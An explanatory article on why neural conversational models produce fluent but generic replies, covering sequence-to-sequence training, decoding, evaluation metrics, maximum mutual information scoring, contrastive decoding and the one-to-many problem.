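# Neural conversational models and open-domain dialogue: why generated replies are fluent but often empty

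## How a neural network was taught to converse

A neural conversational model is a neural network that learns to reply to messages by predicting the next turn in recorded conversations. Researchers built the first such systems around 2015 and trained them on Twitter posts, helpdesk chats and film subtitles. The networks learned only from these examples, without written rules about grammar, topics or manners. Their replies were fluent almost from the start, but many were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry", which would fit almost any message. Others contradicted what the same speaker had said a moment before. Generic replies are the clearest example of empty replies, which read well but add almost nothing specific to the message they answer. Researchers have disagreed since the first systems about why networks trained on tens of millions of human replies so often produce empty ones.

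### Talk without a task

In *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2021) distinguish task-oriented agents, which do things like find a restaurant or place a call for the user, from chatbots, which imitate casual conversation. Conversation on any subject with no fixed task is called open-domain dialogue. Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015) point out in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* that goal-driven systems usually come with a measure of success tied to the task, such as whether a traveller got the ticket. Open-domain dialogue has no such measure, so it is hard to score, and nothing automatically marks "I don't know" as a failure.

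The earliest chatbots followed hand-written rules. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, looked for keywords in the user's sentence and turned the sentence into a question, as a psychotherapist might. When no keyword matched, it gave a stock reply such as "PLEASE GO ON". Empty replies therefore predate neural chatbots, although a programmer wrote ELIZA's deliberately. Retrieval systems searched a store of recorded conversations for the closest match to the new message and copied a human reply.

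Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, treated replying as a kind of translation, from a Twitter post into its reply. Their system learned from about 1.3 million Twitter conversations. Off-the-shelf translation software mostly parroted the post (a remark that a soup smelled gorgeous came back as "you smell gorgeous"), so they added a penalty for repeating its words. For each comparison, they took 200 posts and asked three paid judges per post which of two replies suited it better. The judges preferred the system's reply to the one a person had written in about 15% of cases, and to a common reply drawn at random in 88%. The second figure is early but weak evidence that people dislike generic replies, because a common reply drawn at random often misses the topic altogether, as in a published example where "good job" answers a plea for help with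 a home makeover contest.

### The sequence-to-sequence model

The neural systems of 2015 still treated replying as a form of translation, but they used neural networks to do it. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) had described a model that translated English sentences into French using two recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a string one word at a time and carries a running state, a long list of numbers, from each word to the next. The first network, the encoder, reads the input, and its state after the last word has to represent the whole sentence. The second, the decoder, starts from that state and writes the output. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) had described the same two-part design a few months earlier.

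Take a recorded exchange in which one person asks "Where were you?" and the other answers "At work." The encoder reads the question. The decoder then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of opening the reply. Suppose (the figures are invented) that "I" gets 0.40, "at" gets 0.35, "nowhere" gets 0.10, and all other words share the remaining 0.15. Once the reply has begun with "at", the decoder gives "work" 0.6 and "home" 0.3. After "at work" it gives 0.9 to a special end marker, which closes the reply. The probability of the whole recorded reply is the product of these steps, 0.35 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.19. In general, for a message $X$ and a reply $Y$ made up of the words $y_1$ to $y_n$, with the end marker as the last of them,

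$$p(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Training raises this number for replies that people really gave. Sutskever and colleagues use likelihood training, which maximises the average of $\log p(Y \mid X)$ over all the recorded pairs. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each word contributes its own term. On the exchange above, training would raise 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9 slightly. Since the probabilities at each step must add up to one, "home" would become a little less likely, although "At home" would have been a good answer. The network's training consists entirely of millions of such adjustments, one recorded reply after another.

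During training, the decoder predicts each word of a reply given the recorded words before it. In a live conversation there is no recorded reply, so the decoder continues from the words it has already produced, and a poor opening word affects the rest of the reply.

### From probabilities to a reply

A trained network outputs only probabilities. Decoding turns them into one reply, and three basic decoding procedures recur in the literature.

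Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step and cannot revise earlier choices. In the example, it starts with "I". If the most probable continuations are then "was" at 0.3, "out" at 0.4 and the end marker at 0.9, the reply is "I was out". Its probability is about 0.04, less than a quarter of the probability of "At work".

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial replies at each step. With a beam of two, it would keep "I" and "at" after the first step, extend each with every word in the vocabulary, and again keep the best two, which are "at work" (0.21) and "I was" (0.12). "At work" then ends with a probability of 0.19. No extension of "I was" can exceed that, because every further word multiplies its probability by a number below one, so beam search returns "At work". Sutskever and colleagues found that in translation a beam of two gave most of the benefit. Dialogue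 researchers have used beams as large as 200.

Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. It would open with "I" four times in ten and give "At work" as the full reply about one time in five. It would occasionally produce something bizarre, because it can also draw any of the other words, which together have a probability of 0.15. Later variants such as nucleus sampling exclude these unlikely words before drawing.

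### Perplexity, BLEU and distinct-n

To compare models, researchers needed numbers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts recorded text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum \log p(Y \mid X)\right),$$

where the sum runs over all the recorded replies in the test and $N$ is the number of words in them. For "At work" and its end marker, the invented figures give about 1.7. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among eight words, and lower is better.

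Perplexity depends only on the probability a model assigns to the reply a person gave, so a model can have low perplexity and still produce poor replies. In *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015) trained recurrent networks on film scripts. Their best model reached a perplexity of 26.8, against 53.3 for the best n-gram model, an older type that predicts each word from counts of the few words before it. But when they used beam search to find their best model's most probable replies, most were generic, though replies sampled from the same model contained many topical words.

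*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) scores machine translations by their overlap with one or more reference texts written by people. It calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in a reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. Two corrections prevent inflated scores. A word counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so "the the the the the the the", set against "The cat is on the mat", scores two out of seven on single words. Output shorter than the reference also receives a brevity penalty, because the two-word output "of the" could otherwise score perfectly on words and pairs. The measure is questionable for conversation, where a good reply may share no word with the recorded one.

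On the hundred-point BLEU scale, Sutskever and colleagues scored 34.8 in translating English into French. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a standard sequence-to-sequence model on 23 million Twitter exchanges, and it scored 4.31.

The same paper introduced two measures of variety. Distinct-1 is the number of different words across all of a system's replies, divided by the total number of words; distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs, divided by the same total. With a beam of 200, the Twitter model scored 0.023 and 0.107, so it used about 23 different words per thousand. A similar model trained on film subtitles scored 0.0056 and 0.0136. Greedy decoding on Twitter scored slightly higher than beam search, at 0.032 and 0.148, which Li and colleagues attributed to search errors that lead it away from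 the most probable reply. Both ratios fall as the amount of text grows, because common words recur, so they are fair only for comparing systems that answer the same messages at similar length.

Greater variety also doesn't guarantee better replies. A version of Ritter's translation system scored 0.098 on distinct-1, a measure of variety, four times the neural baseline's score. But when human judges compared both with the improved model that Li and colleagues proposed, they rated the translation system further below it (by 0.29) than the neural baseline (by 0.11).

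### Vinyals and Le's experiment

Vinyals and Le (2015) made the approach famous with *A Neural Conversational Model*, a short paper in which they are candid about its limits. They took the sequence-to-sequence model almost unchanged and trained it on two very different datasets to predict the next turn from the conversation so far.

One training set contained chats from an IT helpdesk, where staff helped users with problems such as passwords, browsers and remote access. A typical chat ran to 400 words, and the set had 30 million tokens (words and punctuation marks). The network reached a perplexity of 8, against 18 for an n-gram model. In a sample session about remote access, the network asks for the operating system and the error message, then sends the user to a web page, and the user replies "yes, now it works!" In a less impressive session about a crashing browser, the user says that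 the machine runs Linux, and a few turns later the network asks whether it is Windows XP or Windows 7.

The other collection, of film subtitles, was far larger and messier, with 62 million training sentences, or 923 million tokens. Subtitles do not record who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated every sentence as a reply to the one before it, even where the same character was still talking. The neural model's perplexity on the subtitles was 17, against 28 for an n-gram model based on five-word strings. The neural model did better on both collections, but the figures for one should not be compared with those for the other, because helpdesk staff repeat themselves and film characters talk about all kinds of things.

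The subtitle model is the open-domain one, and its answers in the sample conversations are mixed. It answers correctly that a cat has a tail and cannot fly, but says that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. Most of the questions did not occur in the training data, so the network was doing more than looking up stored answers. On harder subjects its replies say little. When someone who complains of being "quite upset now" repeatedly asks it to define morality, it replies "i'm not ashamed of being a philosopher!", then "i don't have ethics", and later several variations of "i don't know". Finally asked what it likes to talk about, it answers "nothing". These replies are all grammatical and could plausibly be lines from a film.

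Another exchange became the standard illustration of inconsistency. When asked "what is your job?", the model replies "i'm a lawyer", but when asked "what do you do?" next, it replies "i'm a doctor". Vinyals and Le judged this lack of a stable personality a more serious drawback than the model's short answers.

Four human judges also compared the subtitle model's answers to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a popular chatbot that the paper describes as rule-based. A result counted when at least three judges agreed. They preferred the neural model on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60, called 20 a tie, and disagreed on 23. The neural model therefore won about 62% of the 157 questions with a winner. The win was clear, but CleverBot was a weak opponent. When asked whether the sky is blue or black, it replied that it was 200 years old. The test also could not reveal most of the neural model's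 known faults. The judges saw each question in isolation, so they could not notice the model contradicting itself or repeating an answer. They also had no human replies for comparison, which would have shown how far short both programs fell.

Vinyals and Le report in their abstract that the model converses well despite optimising "the wrong objective function". They explain that the aims of human communication are usually longer-term and "based on exchange of information rather than next step prediction". A speaker wants to find something out or get something across. Likelihood training only teaches a network to predict which words came next in the record, and the network can become very good at that without getting closer to the speaker's aim.

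### Two senses of "empty"

Complaints about empty replies mix up single replies that say little with large numbers of replies that all say the same thing. These two problems need different evidence.

Philosophy of language offers a standard for judging a single reply. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) held that people in conversation normally cooperate, each making the contribution that their shared purpose requires at that point. He set out maxims under four headings: quantity, quality (do not say what you believe false or lack evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). The first maxim of quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and the second is not to give more information than that. Grice compared this to mending a car, where a helper should hand over four screws if four are needed, not two or six.

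By this standard "I don't know" is a poor answer to "What is your name?", but it was the most probable reply when Li and colleagues put that question to a model trained on 20 million subtitle pairs. The model also gave a respectable probability to a specific answer, "My name is Robert", but ranked it much further down the list. Its average log-probability was −1.55, against −0.91 for "I don't know", or roughly 0.21 per word against 0.40.

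Short or common replies don't always break the maxim. "I'm good, thanks" answers "How are you?" with about as much information as the question asks for. Grice also allows that maxims can clash. A speaker who lacks the evidence for a fuller answer would break the maxim of quality by giving one, so "I don't know" is the right reply. How much information is required depends on the purpose of the conversation, which makes the maxim hard to apply to open-domain dialogue, because a casual chat has hardly any fixed purpose. Grice recognized this difficulty and said that in a chat over the garden wall, the common aim is for each party to take on, for the time being, the other's passing interests. That is enough to fault a reply that ignores what the other person has just brought up, but not to give replies a score.

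Grice's account also suggests why an empty reply can pass unnoticed. Listeners assume that the speaker is cooperating, so they look for the point of a remark that seems to have none. ELIZA benefited from this assumption. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", Jurafsky and Martin explain, the patient assumes the therapist has some purpose in asking, rather than concluding that the therapist has never heard of boats. A judge who reads one reply to one question may well make the same assumption about a chatbot.

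Sameness across many replies can't be seen in any single reply, only in the whole collection. Distinct-n is one attempt to measure it, and a blunter one is to count stock phrases. Li and colleagues found that four strings made up 32% of all the replies their standard subtitle model generated: "Oh my god", a polite doubt that something is a good idea, "I don't know", and "I don't know what you are talking about". In the training subtitles, only 0.45% of sentences contained "I don't know", which they already considered a high rate for such varied material. The first figure counts four whole replies and the second a single phrase, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain. As they remark, one such reply might go unnoticed in a natural conversation, but a program that always answers this way starts to look uncooperative.

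The two kinds of emptiness often occur together, as they do in that 32%, but either can occur alone. A system's replies might all be worded differently and still contain nothing about the message. Or the system might give thousands of people the same sensible, informative advice, so that each reply is acceptable but the collection is monotonous. This second problem is called homogeneity, and rating replies one at a time will not detect it.

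Four explanations of generic replies have competed since 2015, each with some basis in these early papers. Li and colleagues attribute generic replies to the way replies are scored, since a system that looks for the most probable reply to a message will tend to find one that is probable after almost any message. Another explanation starts from the finding of Ritter and colleagues that replying is harder than translating, partly because one post can have so many different replies. A network that must spread its probability over all of them may end up with a phrase compatible with any of them. Vinyals and Le note that their model lacks general knowledge of the world and any aim beyond the next turn, and without these a speaker has little reason to be specific. Serban and colleagues suggest several causes for their film-script models, including a shortage of data, which may lead a network to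 learn only the most frequent utterances. If they are right about the data, a large enough network trained on enough conversation should stop giving generic replies without any change of method.

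## The view that the reply is chosen by the wrong score

Li and colleagues blame generic replies on the rule of always choosing the most probable reply. That rule suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. In conversation, each specific reply is rare, so the most probable reply is usually a safe one.

Suppose people answer any given question with "I don't know" 1% of the time and with any other single reply at most 0.2% of the time. A system that always returns the most probable reply will then say "I don't know" every time. The subtitle model fits this pattern, since four stock replies make up nearly a third of its output. Jiwei Li, the paper's lead author, later wrote in his dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), that dull replies are all dull in a similar way, whereas diverse replies are diverse in different ways.

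The proposed remedy is to score a reply by how much it depends on the message it answers. For example, someone can guess the question from the reply "My name is Robert" but not from "I don't know."

### The mutual information score

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a message $S$ and a reply $T$ it is

$$\log \frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)},$$

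where $p(S,T)$ is the probability of meeting the two together, and $p(S)$ and $p(T)$ are the probabilities of meeting each one anywhere. Since $p(S,T) = p(S)\,p(T \mid S)$, the factor $p(S)$ cancels and leaves $\log p(T \mid S) - \log p(T)$. This is zero when the reply is as likely after this message as after any other, and positive when the message makes it likelier.

Choosing the reply with the highest value is the maximum mutual information criterion, or MMI, which speech recognition researchers had used since the 1980s. Li and colleagues added a weight $\lambda$ that sets how heavily to penalise a reply for being common:

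$$\text{score}(T) = \log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary likelihood score, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the full mutual information.

In the earlier example, the subtitle model's likelihood scores for replies to "What is your name?" were −0.91 for "I don't know" and −1.55 for "My name is Robert". Suppose the two replies have log-probabilities of −1.0 and −3.0 per word when there is no message (these two values are invented). With $\lambda = 0.5$, "I don't know" scores −0.91 + 0.5 = −0.41, and "My name is Robert" scores −1.55 + 1.5 = −0.05. With these figures, the specific reply wins for any $\lambda$ above 0.32.

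Bayes' theorem gives the same score another form. It states that $\log p(T) = \log p(T \mid S) + \log p(S) - \log p(S \mid T)$. Putting this into the score gives

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T) - \lambda \log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every candidate reply, so it can't affect which one wins, and dropping it leaves

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T).$$

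The new term, $p(S \mid T)$, is the probability of the message given the reply, which expresses the guessing game with Robert's name as a formula. Li and colleagues call the version that subtracts $\log p(T)$ MMI-antiLM, because it penalizes replies that are probable under a language model (a model of how probable a string of words is). They call the version with $p(S \mid T)$ MMI-bidi, for bidirectional. The two are mathematically equivalent, but in practice they rely on different estimated probabilities and go wrong in different ways.

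### Likelihood training with a new score on top

Li and colleagues applied MMI only when choosing a reply, although the term "objective function" in their paper's title usually means the quantity that training optimises. Training on MMI directly would have been difficult, and every new value of $\lambda$ would have meant training again from scratch. Instead, they trained one network by likelihood to predict replies from messages, and another by likelihood to predict messages from replies. Any gain therefore came from replies to which a likelihood-trained network already assigned some probability.

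Each form also needed a workaround. MMI-antiLM rewards improbable strings, including garbled English. A $\lambda$ below 1 should protect against this, because $\log p(T \mid S)$ penalises a garbled reply in full and the subtraction cancels only part of the penalty, but some ungrammatical replies still scored highest. Li and colleagues noticed that the garbled stretches tended to come late in long sentences, where the words already generated influence the decoder more than the message does. They also reasoned that the opening words largely determine the rest of a reply. So they subtracted the language model's score for the first few words only. A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than this abrupt cut-off.

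MMI-bidi uses the probability of the message given the reply, $p(S \mid T)$, which can be calculated only once the reply is complete. It therefore cannot guide a search that builds the reply word by word, and there are too many possible replies to try them all. Li and colleagues instead used ordinary likelihood to generate a long list of finished candidates, with a beam of 200, and re-ranked them with the reverse network. The candidates are mostly grammatical, which avoids the garbling, but re-ranking can only promote a reply that is already on the list.

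That is a serious restriction because beam search tends to fill its list with near-duplicates. Among the top candidates for "What is your name?" were "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir." Jiwei Li's dissertation modifies beam search to loosen this restriction. At each step, the modified search ranks the possible next words for each partial reply and subtracts a larger penalty from the scores of lower-ranked words. If the partial replies are "he" and "it", then "it is", the best continuation of "it", can rank above "he has", the second-best continuation of "he", even when "he has" is more probable. The replies in the list then come from more varied openings.

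In both forms, the final score also included a term for the reply's length. Li and colleagues chose its weight and $\lambda$ to maximise BLEU on a separate set of conversations.

### What changed in the replies

Both forms beat the baseline on both collections, by the measures that Li and colleagues used:

| System | Twitter BLEU | Twitter distinct-1 | Subtitles BLEU | Subtitles distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
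| Likelihood baseline | 4.31 | 0.023 | 1.28 | 0.0056 |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 1.74 | 0.0184 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 1.44 | 0.0103 |

On Twitter, MMI-bidi more than doubled the proportion of distinct words. On subtitles, MMI-antiLM did better than MMI-bidi, which Li and colleagues attribute to candidate lists so uniformly dull that re-ranking had little to work with. The explanation is plausible, but the ordering may not be reliable, because the dissertation gives quite different subtitle figures that put MMI-bidi ahead, with BLEU at 7.16 for the baseline, 7.60 for MMI-antiLM and 8.26 for MMI-bidi. MMI beats the baseline in both sets of results.

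The sample replies, drawn at random according to the paper, give a better idea of the change. When a Twitter user mentions a song played at their parents' wedding, the baseline's reply is "I have no idea what you're talking about" and MMI-bidi's is "How old are they??" Some of the subtitle replies are specific without being good. MMI-antiLM's reply to "I'm losing my grip" is "I'm the only one in the world." The top candidates for "What is your name?" begin with "Blue!" and then "Peter.", and those for "How old are you?" include "Long." The score rewards a reply for being tied to the message but has no term for whether it is true or sensible.

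The paper interprets its human comparison with too little caution. Five judges compared each pair of replies for 1,000 Twitter messages, and MMI-bidi beat the baseline by 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.14. But the judges were told to prefer replies that were more specific to the message over generic ones. MMI-bidi selects replies for that same property, so the instruction largely determined which system would win. The result shows that judges can see the extra specificity, but not whether people would prefer the replies by their own standards. Even with the instruction, the advantage was small.

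Other judges, on different days and without that instruction, rated the overall quality of the MMI-bidi replies at 3.84 out of 5. They did not rate the baseline, so there is no score to compare this with. Like the instruction, the automatic scores work against dull replies. The Twitter test conversations were chosen partly for their interesting replies, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that dull replies will tend to score lower on them.

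They could have made the replies more varied by sampling, but they thought it better to find a proper objective and optimise it exactly than to "cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it". Their own method fell short of that standard, because one form applied its penalty only to the first few words and the other re-ranked a list generated with the score they were rejecting.

### Relevance and variety

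Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, object that MMI-bidi does not, broadly speaking, promote diversity. It scores how predictable the message is from the reply, which they call relevance. If a thousand people send the same message, MMI-bidi will give all of them the same reply, because its score does not depend on any other reply. Variety across a collection of replies increases only because the messages differ. MMI therefore targets one sense of "empty", single replies that ignore the message, but does not address the other, homogeneity across replies.

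These gains do not appear everywhere. In *SMRT Chatbots* (Khayrallah and Sedoc, 2020), the same two researchers used a reverse model to re-rank lists of 100 candidates on DailyDialog, a set of about 80,000 turns written for English learners. Re-ranking lowered METEOR, another measure of overlap with human replies, from 12.8 to 12.7, and lowered the proportion of distinct word pairs from 11.6% to 10.1%. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 but analysed only 0.1, which had done best on the quality measures, so the reverse model had little influence. They also did not ask people to compare replies with and without MMI. Still, a fair attempt to replicate the method on a different kind of data reduced the diversity it was meant to promote, which suggests that the benefit depends on the candidate list and the model that produced it.

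Khayrallah and Sedoc's stronger evidence against this view comes from testing the likelihood score itself. For each message in the training data, they compared the model's average per-word score for "I don't know." with its score for the recorded reply. An ordinary baseline model scored "I don't know." higher 71.5% of the time, even though it had been trained on the recorded replies. They then searched widely over training settings, such as vocabulary size and the amount of label smoothing, which discourages a network from putting nearly all its probability on one word. In the best model, the figure was below 5%. Both models scored replies by likelihood, so likelihood scoring does not by itself rank "I don't know." above the recorded reply. Khayrallah and Sedoc conclude that researchers should correct the data or the model before decoding begins.

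The tuned model's replies were still rather dull. On a five-point scale, human raters gave them 2.7 for interestingness, against 2.6 for the baseline's replies and 4.0 for replies written by people. Tuning can stop a model from ranking "I don't know" above the recorded reply without making its own replies much more interesting.

Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, treat the wrong objective as one of four diagnoses, alongside too little variability in the model, too weak a signal from the message, and overconfident predictions. They find the theory behind MMI elegant but object on practical grounds that it needs a reverse model, a very wide beam and weights not learned from the training data. The objection to the beam is the weakest, since Li and colleagues found that cutting its width from 200 to 20 lowered BLEU by only 0.14 points.

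### Subtracting one model's score from another's

The idea of subtracting what a model would say anyway was designed for recurrent networks, but it has since been used with newer models. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022; a different group from the one that proposed MMI for dialogue) subtracted the log-probabilities of a small language model from those of a large one. They had noticed that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more, so the difference should favour what only the large model does well. They note that if the same model is used for both and the subtracted copy sees less of the context, their score becomes the MMI score. They also connect the method to Grice. The large model stands for a knowledgeable speaker and the small one for a less informed listener, and a word that the listener could have predicted carries little information.

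The subtraction caused the same trouble as in MMI-antiLM. In one example, the large model gave the nonsense word "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model's probability was tens of thousands of times lower, so "NetMessage" scored higher than every sensible word. The opposite error occurred with "unicorn", which the models handle in two pieces. After "unic", both models give the correct ending a probability close to one, so the difference between them is close to zero and the ending scores badly.

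Li, Holtzman and colleagues fixed both errors with one filter, which allows only words at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most probable word. Without the filter, the text's score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a body of generated text resembles human text (1 is best), fell from 0.92 to 0.01. The filter works better than penalising only the opening words because it protects grammar throughout the reply.

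They tested the method on continuing news, Wikipedia and story passages, not on conversation. Judges chose its continuations as more coherent 2.6 times as often as those from nucleus sampling, and as more fluent 1.4 times as often. Most of the gain came from subtracting a weaker model's scores, and little came from hiding the context, the part that corresponds to MMI. When both models saw the whole prompt, judges found the results almost as coherent, preferring the version with hidden context by 42% to 40%.

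By 2026 contrastive decoding had become a family of methods. In their survey of decoding, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, treat it as one of three current paradigms and give a general formula for the probability of the next word:

$$\text{softmax}\big(z^{+} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big).$$

Here $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the raw scores that the favoured and subtracted models give each word, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. If the subtracted model is the same model without the message, this formula ranks the next words exactly as MMI-antiLM does with $\lambda = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to the $\lambda = 0.5$ of the worked example. Context-aware decoding, one of the methods in the survey, does nearly this by comparing a model's output with and without its context.

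Other researchers have changed what they subtract. In *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted a model to one user's past writing and subtracted a general-purpose model's scores, to steer the text away from what anyone might write. On five tasks, including headlines and reviews, overlap with the user's own text rose by an average of 10.57% over a model trained on the task but not on the user. The gain was 5.67% over a model adapted to the user but used without the contrast, and part of that probably came from an extra round of training.

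*Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent method most similar to MMI-antiLM. It runs the model once on an empty context, stores the resulting scores, and subtracts a fraction of them at every later step, together with a penalty for repeating recent words. This lowers the scores of common words such as "the" relative to words that the context makes more likely. Because the stored scores never change, the method takes only about 1% more time per word, compared with roughly 50% more for contrastive decoding with a second model.

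The correction helps models that produce very repetitive text much more than models that already write reasonably well. On Wikipedia passages with nucleus sampling, the MAUVE score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, rose from 2.81 to 14.71 on a hundred-point scale. LLaMA-3-8B, a model of the same size, rose only from 84.07 to 86.62. Ding and colleagues relied on automatic measures and other language models as judges, and they say that more human evaluation is needed.

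*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) also descends from MMI-bidi. The method shows a small language model only a response, has it infer the instruction, and scores the response by the word overlap between the inferred and real instructions. Wang and colleagues use this score to pick the best of 16 sampled responses, much as Li and colleagues re-ranked their lists. Wang and colleagues also use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which brings the reverse score into training, a step Li and colleagues had put off.

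Their results support Khayrallah and Sedoc's point about relevance. In the benchmark, a system has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Backward inference, averaged over 13 small models, reached 59.6% on questions that test whether a response is on topic, compared with 27.3% for the best method that asked the same models to judge directly. It reached 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on following precise instructions, all close to guessing. The researchers left out the safety questions, where the correct response is to refuse. An honest "I don't know" poses a similar problem, because it can be the right reply even though nobody could work out the question from it.

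## The view that conversation has no single right reply to learn

The mutual information score changes only how a system picks a reply after likelihood training. Another explanation, called the one-to-many problem, is that the trouble comes from the recorded conversations. A sentence has a few correct translations, which all mean the same thing, but a message has many good replies that mean different things. *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "What are you going to do?", which someone might answer with "having lunch", "watching movies" or "sleeping". The question doesn't favour any of these answers, and earlier turns only partly narrow the choice.

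In principle, likelihood training can handle prompts that have many good replies. A network scores best in training when the probability it gives each reply matches how often that reply follows the prompt in the data. The probabilities therefore preserve the variety of replies, although a system that returns only the most probable one loses that variety.

A real network falls short of this ideal because most messages occur only once, so it has to learn from replies to similar messages. It then favours the words that those replies share. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) lists six replies to "I would add Metropolis to the list", a remark about a film. Three of them contain the word "film", but only one mentions the director and only one the background art. A reply built from the most common words would be something like "I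 like this film", which would suit any film. By contrast, the paper's two French translations of the remark differ only in the verb.

### Shuffling a translation corpus

Wei and colleagues tested the idea by giving a translation system the same difficulty. They took 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences and randomly reassigned the German sentences in a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the pairs. They trained the same kind of network, with the same settings, on each version. For comparison, they trained it on 221,000 exchanges from film scripts.

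Besides BLEU, the evaluation measured output length and word entropy, which is higher when a system spreads its output more evenly over more words. If the logarithms are to base 2, as is usual, an entropy of 10 corresponds to an even choice among about 1,000 words, and each drop of 1 halves that number.

| Training data | BLEU | Length, as % of human text | Word entropy | Word entropy of human text |
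|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 1.84 | 81.3 | 7.92 | 8.91 |
| Translation, unshuffled | 27.2 | 98.9 | 9.98 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 24.4 | 97.9 | 9.81 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 21.1 | 96.6 | 9.66 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 17.2 | 92.6 | 9.39 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 0.024 | 74.0 | 4.46 | 10.2 |

Shuffling made the translations shorter and their vocabulary narrower and more common, much as in dialogue. Wei and colleagues conclude that the one-to-many problem could be one cause of short and meaningless replies.

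The experiment doesn't support even that, because shuffling changes two things at once. It pairs similar English sentences with German sentences that differ in meaning, as the test requires, but it also removes the link between source and target. A random German sentence isn't a valid translation of the English sentence it is paired with, whereas "having lunch" is a good answer to "What are you going to do?" When every pair is random, the English input contains no information about the German output, so the network can learn only what German sentences are like in general. Its most probable output is then likely to be short and common. The same would happen to any system without a useful input, whether or not its task allows several answers.

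The partly shuffled versions fit this reading. With half the pairs shuffled, the correct translation should still get about half the probability, while the other half spreads over millions of unrelated sentences. The correct translation is then still the most probable by a wide margin, so the output should hardly change. Length fell by only about two percentage points, and even with 75% of the pairs shuffled it was well above the dialogue system's. The output collapsed only when no true pairs remained. On word entropy, the dialogue system fell 0.99 short of human text and the 75% version 0.81 short, so dialogue looks like a translation corpus in which most of the pairs are wrong. A weak link between message and reply, which Jiang and de Rijke list as a separate diagnosis, explains this at least as well as an abundance of valid replies.

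Wei and colleagues also report a result they admit they can't explain. They tested how accurately a linear regression on the network's internal state recovers its position in the sentence, which earlier research had connected with producing output of the right length. For the decoder, the fit ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) was 0.87 in ordinary translation and 0.17 in dialogue. Partly shuffling the translation data lowered the fit to between 0.62 and 0.72, but the fully shuffled version, which should have been the most like dialogue, had a fit of 0.85.

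The translation corpus was about 26 times larger than the dialogue corpus, which could explain some of the gap between dialogue and ordinary translation. The size difference cannot explain the effect of shuffling, since every shuffled version had the same 5.8 million pairs. Khayrallah and Sedoc point out that smaller conversation corpora have a narrower vocabulary and cover fewer topics, which leads to poor and repetitive replies. A translation model trained on 221,000 unshuffled pairs would have shown how much of the gap was due to size, but Wei and colleagues do not report one.

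Translation can also have several valid outputs, so it differs less sharply from dialogue than the contrast requires. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, trace several faults of translation systems, including too little variety and too few rare words, partly to this and partly to noisy training data. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) comes closer to the test that dialogue needs, because it varies the number of valid outputs while keeping the link between input and output. It measures how far several human translators agree on each sentence. Where they agreed less, the model's probabilities were much flatter and beam search made more errors. This is better evidence than shuffling that many valid outputs cause problems by themselves, although it concerns translation and the problems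 it found are not generic replies.

### Choosing the words and putting them in order

Wu and colleagues tried to derive the preference for generic replies from the training objective. They split the probability of a reply $y$ to a message $x$ into two parts:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(S(y) \mid x) + \log p(y \mid S(y), x),$$

where $S(y)$ is the set of words in the reply. The first part is the probability of choosing those words, and the second is the probability of putting them in that order. The split describes the objective and does not mean that a network works in two stages.

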